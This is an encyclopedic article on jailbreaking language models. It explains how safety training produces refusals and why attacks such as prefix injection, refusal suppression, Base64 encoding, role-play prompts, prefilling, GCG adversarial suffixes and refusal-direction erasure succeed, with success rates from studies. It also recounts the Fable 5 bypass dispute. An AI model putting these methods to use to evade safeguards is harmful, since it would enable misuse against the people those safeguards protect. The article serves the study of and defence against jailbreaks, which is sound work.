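# Jailbreaking: attacks on the safety training of language models

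## What a jailbreak attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. The model is usually a large language model, a program that replies to text with text, and the request is usually for help with a crime, a weapon or a cyberattack. People began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave one of the first systematic accounts of why they work. Developers have been patching their models ever since, but attackers have kept finding new jailbreaks.

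### How refusal gets into a model

Developers build a chat model in roughly three stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming and chemistry, including dangerous chemistry unless someone filters it out of the data. In instruction tuning, developers train the network further on requests and good replies, so that it answers a question where a purely pretrained model might continue with more questions. Finally, in safety training, they use human preference judgements and feedback from other AI models to reward the network for refusing certain categories of request.

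What the last stage changes is a probability. A model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

that is, it produces one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. Safety training shifts $\theta$ so that, for prompts resembling the harmful ones in the training data, replies that open with a refusal take most of the probability. It adds no step that looks up whether the person asking has permission. A file server does have such a step: the operating system checks the user's rights before it opens the file, and no rewording of the request affects the check. In a language model the same weights compute the refusal and the answer, and which of them comes out depends on $x$, which the attacker writes.

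### The attack surface

In computer security, a system's "attack surface" is all the points where an attacker can feed it input and affect what it does. A web server's attack surface includes open network ports, login forms and file uploads, and engineers shrink it by closing whatever the service doesn't need. A chat model's main opening is the prompt, which engineers can't close without making the product unusable. Input can be anything the model can read, including other languages, ciphers, computer code and very long documents. If an application lets the model browse the web or open e-mail, every page and message also becomes part of the surface.

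Behind the opening sits the capability. Safety training makes a harmful answer improbable, but most of the knowledge that would go into the answer stays in the weights. (If it had gone, rewording the question could not bring it back.)

Wei and colleagues turned this into a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants and can do. A restricted behaviour is one that a safety-trained model has learned to avoid. The attacker has a prompt $P$ asking for such a behaviour, submits a modified prompt $P'$ instead, and succeeds if the reply is on topic for $P$. Their mild example of $P$ is a question about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The attacker has black-box access, which means they can type into the chat interface and read the replies. They can't see the weights or training data, or edit the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the message history. The attack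 may be adaptive, so the attacker can choose each new $P'$ based on the model's earlier replies. Wei and colleagues attribute successful attacks to two failure modes of safety training, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Several related attacks fall outside this definition, though people often call them jailbreaks too. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in a web page or e-mail so that a model reading it for the user will follow them. The planted instruction can be an ordinary one, such as forwarding a file, which safety training against harmful content isn't meant to catch. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection as a jailbreaking technique.

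Wei and colleagues point out that a jailbreak targets an unsafe capability, so the model does competently what its developer taught it to refuse. Adversarial examples, an older kind of attack, aim to cause a mistake, such as altering a few pixels so that an image classifier takes one animal for another. Wei and colleagues add that one jailbreak can often be used for many different requests, and that people can usually tell what it does by reading it.

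Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning requires no clever prompt and, unlike a prompt, permanently changes the model.

### Layers of safeguard

Trained refusal is a model-level safeguard. It is part of the model's weights, so it is present wherever they are run. Companies that serve a model over the internet can also add system-level safeguards around it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise treats model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers. A person running open weights at home can leave out all the system-level safeguards.

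So a report that someone has jailbroken a model is incomplete unless it states which layers were running. OpenAI's direct jailbreak evaluation leaves out some of the production safeguards to isolate the model's own robustness, according to the security firm Penligent. The benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) tests proprietary models through their makers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without classifiers, on the reasoning that a motivated attacker would encounter them that way. Both choices are sensible, but their results aren't directly comparable.

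### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Take $N$ harmful requests, apply the attack to each, and count the share of replies that a judge marks as compliance:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(P_i, r_i),$$

where $r_i$ is the reply and $J$ is 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise. Most of the room for disagreement is in $J$, which may be a human rater or another language model working from a rubric. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. A recipe for a bath bomb in reply to a question about bombs went into the unclear pile.

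The number of attempts matters as much. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. On its chemical-weapons test in November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be about 95% at the higher rate and about half at the lower one. Real attempts are not independent, and a monitored account may not last for fifty, but a low single-attempt rate is still less reassuring than it looks. Conley and Chang (2026) also found, in the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, that testing over several turns ranks the models differently from testing with single prompts.

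The non-profit FAR.AI measures what a reliable jailbreak would cost instead of the attack success rate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Cost is probably more informative than the success rate for judging a deployed system, because it gives some indication of who could afford the attack. However, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on any of these measures, so Artificial Analysis combines refusal of harmful requests with compliance with harmless ones, giving refusal more weight.

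### Whether the answer is any good

A jailbroken model can give an on-topic answer that is wrong. Wei and colleagues did not grade the quality of answers, and reported only anecdotally that jailbroken answers often seemed informative and accurate. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues introduced the term "jailbreak tax" for the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken. Such a loss is plausible, because a model that has to decode a cipher, stay in character and answer a biology question all at once has more chances to get the biology wrong. If the tax were large and permanent, defenders could count it as protection.

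Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested in May 2026 whether it persists in stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five scientific benchmarks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy on the plain questions. Nineteen of the jailbreaks were based on ciphers, and most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

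Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost on average 33.1% of its baseline performance, or 20.4 percentage points of accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Much of the difference seems to come from how well the models decode the ciphers. In a sample of transcripts, decoding the cipher successfully correlated strongly with answering correctly ($r = 0.793$), and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

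An attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced performance even less, by about 2% on Opus 4.6. It automatically searches for a prefix that gets a request past the classifiers, without changing the question itself. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it evaded the classifiers 92–100% of the time across the three models that Anthropic protects with them.

The older finding still holds, but more narrowly. The size of the tax depends on both the attack and the model, and it shrinks as models get better at the side-task the attack imposes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers' safety arguments should not rely on the tax, and their data support this for questions that mainly require knowledge. The evidence is less clear for long practical tasks. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks still reduced its performance by 40% on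 average. The study tested only Claude models, and its exam questions are a proxy for the help a weapons-builder would need.

### What "universal" means

Zhu and colleagues call Boundary Point Jailbreaking universal because one run of the search yields prefixes that an attacker can put in front of any question. The word has much the same meaning in research on adversarial suffixes, which are optimised strings that an attacker appends to a request. A universal suffix is a single string that works across many requests. A suffix that also works on other models is said to transfer, which is a separate property.

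Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defines a universal jailbreak as a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. An optimisation researcher would call a prefix universal if it worked on every request about one kind of software flaw, but Anthropic might call it narrow. A company's claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore depends on how it defines "universal".

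### The Fable 5 suspension

These definitions began to have legal consequences in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers in place.

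According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday evening about a report that described how it had got past the safeguards. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

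The fullest outside description of the Amazon report is *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Luta Security's founder, Katie Moussouris, who had been shown the report by Anthropic. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the Amazon report.

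The administration saw the event differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model, and that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious. IAPP, citing Politico, quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort". Anthropic replied on 12 June that the jailbreak was narrow, that it amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It added that probably no developer can currently make a model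 perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

This looks like a jailbreak by the test of Wei and colleagues, because Fable 5 refused $P$ but gave much of the requested content in response to a reworded $P'$. However, the test assumes that a developer wants to prevent whatever its model refuses, which was not the case here. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got past the block only on requests within that margin.

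One detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) does not fit that account well. It discloses that in one case the model also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the statement of 12 June had left out. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block. Anthropic also reports that every other model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. That result is relevant to how much harm the output could do, but it does not settle whether a safeguard failed.

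*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. Anthropic did block it, but the extra false alarms are the kind of drawback she had predicted.

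Anthropic is the only source for much of this, including the 99% figure, the head-to-head tests on the report's vulnerabilities, and the statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the public has that verdict only in Anthropic's paraphrase. FAR.AI's July result, in which Fable 5 withstood the attacks, is independent evidence for the safeguards in general, but it does not settle what the Amazon report showed.

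### Grading severity

The dispute was in large part about severity, for which the industry had no common measure. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each step several times more serious than the one below. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
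- Breadth: how many distinct targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Capability gain is scored first, and a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner finds Log4Shell.

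If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon technique would also score zero, no matter how easy it was to use. The score therefore depends on the baseline, and the administration had chosen a different one. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the concern is how close a bypass brings an attacker to Mythos, regardless of the value of the particular output. The scale can account for this concern only if someone shows that the same technique can elicit more than that output.

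In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software vulnerabilities. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Another problem is who does the grading. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, writes from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to outside findings but contest their severity, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

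## Why safety training leaves gaps

The two failure modes that Wei and colleagues describe, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, both come from the way developers train models.

### Competing objectives

A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On most prompts these aims agree. An attacker looks for prompts where they conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very improbable text.

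The simplest case is prefix injection, in which the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. This instruction is harmless, and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it. The agreement then becomes part of $y_{<t}$, the text on which every later token depends. In the pretraining data, refusals rarely come immediately after cheerful agreements, so a refusal becomes improbable. Refusal suppression also makes a refusal improbable. The attacker sets rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal, so the model begins its reply differently and continues from there.

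The training objective has this conflict built in. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 is based. In simplified form, its reinforcement learning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}[\log \pi_\theta].$$

Here $r$ is a reward that stands in for human preferences, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Developers include these two terms to stop the model from producing strange text that happens to score highly. But the terms also penalize any departure from the old model's behavior, including many refusals.

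With $\gamma = 0$, the best possible policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the old model was a million times more likely to comply with a prompt than to refuse, refusal becomes the more likely outcome only if its reward exceeds the reward for complying by about $14\beta$, since $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. The conflict therefore raises the reward needed for refusal on such prompts but doesn't make refusal impossible.

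### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn skills without being trained to refuse harmful requests that use them. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 apparently learned Base64 well enough during pretraining to follow encoded instructions, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in Base64. When the researchers encoded their harmful requests and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests.

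GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with 3% of the requests, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. It was safer here because it could not read the requests. Attackers can use other ciphers, misspellings, less common languages and unusual output formats in the same way against a model that can handle them.

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged. Their 32 curated requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so they covered behaviours that the developers had specifically tried to prevent. The researchers labelled every reply by hand, partly because many were encoded or garbled. The table gives the share of curated requests with which each model complied.

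| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, agreeing opening | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection, neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression, rules inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| Any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

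The neutral greeting and the inverted rules are ablations, versions of an attack with the part thought to make it work removed. On GPT-4, telling the model to open with a greeting succeeded on two of 32 requests, while telling it to open with an agreement succeeded on seven. This suggests that an instruction about the opening words isn't enough by itself to distract the model, but the sample is small, and neither version worked on Claude. The test of refusal suppression is more convincing, because inverting the rules removed the effect on both models.

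For a second test, the researchers had GPT-4 write a larger set of requests and kept 317 that both models refused. They ran only their three best attacks on this set and did not look at it until they had collected the data. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. These pooled figures apply to an attacker who can try all three attacks and recognise when one has worked.

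Training a model to resist one kind of attack can leave it open to others and make it refuse innocent users. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the role-play attack AIM, which worked on GPT-4 for three-quarters of the requests, never worked on Claude. (Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack on Claude scored zero, though their results list 9% for one that added a rant about content policy.) Yet for every curated request, at least one other method got Claude to comply. Claude also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play wrapper, which suggests that the training had tied refusal to the wrapper more than to the harm.

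### The argument about scale

Wei and colleagues argue that making models bigger won't by itself close these gaps. In the case of competing objectives, they reason that the conflict comes from what training maximises, so a larger network trained on the same objective has the same conflict. They add that the attack principles that worked on GPT-3 still worked on GPT-4, with some changes of wording.

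The argument from mismatched generalization is that larger models acquire more skills, and each skill, such as reading a new cipher, gives attackers another way to phrase a harmful request. Attackers can also combine these skills. Refusal does not automatically spread to each new form, so the number of unprotected forms can grow with the model. The doubtful premise is that refusal does not spread. Results from Base64 on two models are weak support for it, and the AIM jailbreak showed the opposite pattern, succeeding on 97% of requests for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% for GPT-4.

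"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A safeguard can block a harmful request only if it recognises it, and an attacker can phrase the request in any form the model understands. If the safeguard understands fewer forms, some harmful requests will get past it, as encoded text would get past a filter that can't decode it.

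Wei and colleagues claim only that parity between a safeguard and the model may be necessary, which seems right for any safeguard that has to let unusual input through. Otherwise, a weak filter can block everything it can't read and accept the false alarms. Parity can't be sufficient, though. Trained refusal uses the same weights as the answer, so it can draw on all of the model's skills, but it still failed on Base64. GPT-4 could decode the request, but its training had not made it refuse after decoding it.

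Jailbreak success also depends on the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) modelled it as a function of the gap in benchmark scores between an attacking model and its target. The median fit implies that an attacker equal to its target succeeds about 31% of the time, and that the rate falls as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. These results suggest that a more capable model is harder for a fixed attacker to break, but an attacker can offset this by using a better model too.

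### Refusals a few tokens deep

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models closed. They asked for studies of open models, and later researchers have done quite a few.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with their base models. When both versions were run over harmful answers, their token predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later on. The researchers also found that a base model with no safety training mostly avoids harmful replies if the start of a refusal is written for it. Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% when they began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

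Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

and pushing the first factor to zero is enough, whatever the second one is. Ordinary training does little to correct this. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn it a penalty.

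Prefilling, or writing the first words of the model's reply, lets an attacker get past the part of the reply that safety training protects. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer produced a 42.1% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Wei and colleagues' threat model excludes prefilling, but anyone running a model with open weights can do it. The result directly supports their claim that a reply that has begun to comply will probably continue.

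Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain the shallowness mathematically in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already predict the rest with some confidence, so it has little left to learn. If it gives the correct next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its prediction is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to its weights. Training then hardly changes the later tokens. The probabilities they measured levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1, so the theorem describes an idealised version of what happens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the same pattern to the longer context behind late tokens, which dilutes the gradient.

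Two studies looked for the conflict inside open models. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) switched off individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing some heads made a jailbreak more successful, and removing others made it less so. Amplifying three of the "continuation" heads raised the success rate on one benchmark from 16% to 64.2%, while amplifying three "safety" heads cut it to 4.4%. The large effect of just a few heads is more informative than the split into two groups, which is expected because the researchers sorted the heads by their effect on the jailbreak.

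In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied prefilling in small open models. The models complied even with requests that their internal activations clearly marked as harmful, so the cause was not a failure to detect the harm. Kwon then blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words. Harmful content fell sharply, including in a base model without safety training, where it fell from 64% to 25%. The tendency to comply therefore looks like ordinary text continuation, much as Wei and colleagues had guessed.

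### Attempts to deepen refusal

If shallowness is a product of the training data, different data should reduce it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on synthetic examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. The success rate of five-token prefill attacks fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and the model lost little of its usefulness. Adversarial suffixes still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

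Later tests found limits to this kind of training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) used much longer prefills and found that models trained this way refused only about 40% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens. Lyu and colleagues inserted a harmful fragment in the middle of a refusal. With 50-token fragments, this attack succeeded 80.4% of the time against ordinary refusal training and 22.3% of the time against Qi and colleagues' method. Training on the worst insertion points reduced the success rate to 3.4%, but a 100-token prefill still succeeded against the resulting model 21.2% of the time.

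Changing the order of the training data also helps. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained three models on preference data sorted from easy to hard. Five types of attack succeeded 20.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.4% after standard training. The models also suppressed harmful text more strongly than models with standard training did well into a reply.

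Other researchers change when the model decides whether to refuse, rather than trying to extend the refusal further into the reply. Partway through a reply, Zhang and colleagues re-insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. This prompts a new refusal and brought Claude Sonnet 4 back above 95% even after 500 harmful tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before answering.

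These results suggest that Wei and colleagues were somewhat too pessimistic to think that competing objectives might require developers to abandon pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can push refusal a good deal deeper. But most of these experiments used models with about seven to nine billion parameters, and a defense that still lets 20% of attacks succeed offers little protection against someone who can try again.

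### Later evidence on size and combined attacks

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran eight of Wei and colleagues' templates on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, allowing ten queries per request. The templates' success rate fell only from 99% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 7 billion. The success rate of suffix attacks fell further, from 99% to 73%, and the computation they needed to reach a 50% success rate rose twentyfold. Most of that rise is probably because each step takes more computation on a network about fifteen times larger.

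Other studies disagree about how model size affects vulnerability to suffix attacks. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that the attacks' success rate rose from 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion, and that GPT models deteriorated less. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found no significant link between size and robustness, but they tested only seven models, from different developers, so they could have detected only a very strong link.

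The evidence is clearer for attacks that work only if the model understands something difficult. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) used an attack that relies on the model's reasoning and found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones of the same family, by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small models were hardly vulnerable to prompts in less common languages, mainly because they handled those languages badly. This matches the earlier Base64 result, but in newer models.

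Training seems to matter more than size. Wei and colleagues said that "scale alone" would not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues found that standard safety training worked less well as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while their own method stayed roughly as effective, though they ran this comparison only once. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. It also suggests that larger models trained against attacks might eventually give defenders the advantage.

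Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an open model with versions available from each stage of its training. The templates succeeded 50% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference optimisation and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later training for other goals apparently weakened the model's refusals, as one would expect if those goals compete with safety.

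Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that one technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, while a combination succeeded 71.4% of the time. They take this as evidence of mismatched generalization, since the model had presumably learned to resist the techniques singly but not together. The 2023 results also showed combinations succeeding more often. The new percentages are fragile because they represent success in one and five of only seven harm categories. The researchers also did not measure the overload of "cognitive resources" they propose as the mechanism.

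### Whether the two failure modes are separable

The same combination could equally illustrate competing objectives, because it includes an expert persona and a demand for a particular output format. Wei and colleagues deliberately mixed both failure modes in their best attacks. Even their Base64 attack doesn't rely on one mode alone. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time, encoding only the reply 6%, and encoding both 34%. They infer that the opening of the reply influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works.

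Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, try to separate competing objectives from mismatched generalization by looking at the training data. Competing objectives arise where the preference data contain responses that are both helpful and harmful, and mismatched generalization arises where those data don't reach. Their taxonomy also needs a third category, for harmful regions with too few examples to make refusal robust, and a fourth for mixed attacks.

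Competing objectives and mismatched generalization may not be cleanly separable. By the formula above, a strong enough reward for refusing outweighs any incentive to comply on the prompts where training applies it, and Claude v1.3 did learn to resist role-play. An attack through competing objectives therefore also needs a prompt that safety training has not adequately covered. Similarly, a model answers an encoded request only because its training to follow instructions extends to encoded text. Most successful jailbreaks therefore probably combine competing objectives, which push the model to answer, with mismatched generalization, which leaves the prompt outside the reach of safety training.

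The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on adversarial prompts in natural language. The success rate of attacks using Wei and colleagues' templates barely changed, from 86% to 83%, while the rate for attacks using suffixes rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute the rise to a mismatch between the training prompts and the strings that optimisation finds. If they are right, more reward on the same kind of prompt would not have helped, and the developers needed to train on different prompts.

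## Adversarial suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking

People wrote most of the jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues tested, and writing a good one took some insight into how models behave. Adversarial suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking, two later attacks, need much less insight. A computer can search for an adversarial suffix automatically, and more computation generally produces a stronger one. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and adding examples strengthens the attack.

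### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, kept the harmful request unchanged and appended 20 tokens, which usually look like gibberish. They searched for tokens that make the model open its reply by agreeing, since a reply that has begun to comply will probably continue. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y^\star$ the desired opening, the search minimises

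$$\mathcal{L}(x,s) = -\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x, s).$$

This loss is zero when the model opens with $y^\star$ with probability 1, and it grows as that opening becomes less likely. The desired opening also restates the request, because a search for a bare "Sure" could settle on a suffix that changes the subject, such as one that gets the model to agree to tell a joke instead.

The search is hard because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly the way they can brighten a pixel. With Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes, and replacing one token can spoil the effect of the others. Earlier automated methods had mostly failed against safety-trained models.

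Zou and colleagues' method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's weights to narrow the search. Replacing one token of a 20-token suffix, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allows $20 \times 32{,}000 = 640{,}000$ swaps, and testing each one exactly means running the model again. The gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of every swap's effect at once. This estimate is often wrong because it assumes the loss changes linearly, while a swap is a large jump, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then tests a random sample from the shortlist exactly, keeps the best swap and repeats hundreds of times.

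A suffix found this way may work for only one request. To get a universal suffix, the researchers added up the loss over many requests $x_j$ and several models $m$:

$$\min_s \sum_m \sum_j \mathcal{L}_m(x_j, s).$$

A swap that helps with one request but hurts with most others raises the total loss, so the search rejects it. In the single-model tests, one suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests for Vicuna-7B and 84% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that considers only one position in the suffix at each step, also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama-2.

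### Transfer in 2023

GCG needs a model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private. But suffixes built on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on several commercial models. The table gives success rates on 388 requests. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked.

| Target | Request alone | Best single suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
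| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models did badly against the attack because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make the two models similar. Even at the time, attacks did not reliably transfer between models, as the results for Claude 2 show.

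In one run, the suffix's transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, apparently because the suffix had begun to exploit quirks of the models used to build it. One of the researchers raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to nearly 100% by rephrasing each failed request by hand, spending up to 30 seconds on each.

### What a suffix does inside the model

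A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied these activations in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged them over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

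They computed this vector at many points in each network and kept the one that best controlled refusal. Erasing this "refusal direction" from the activations made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

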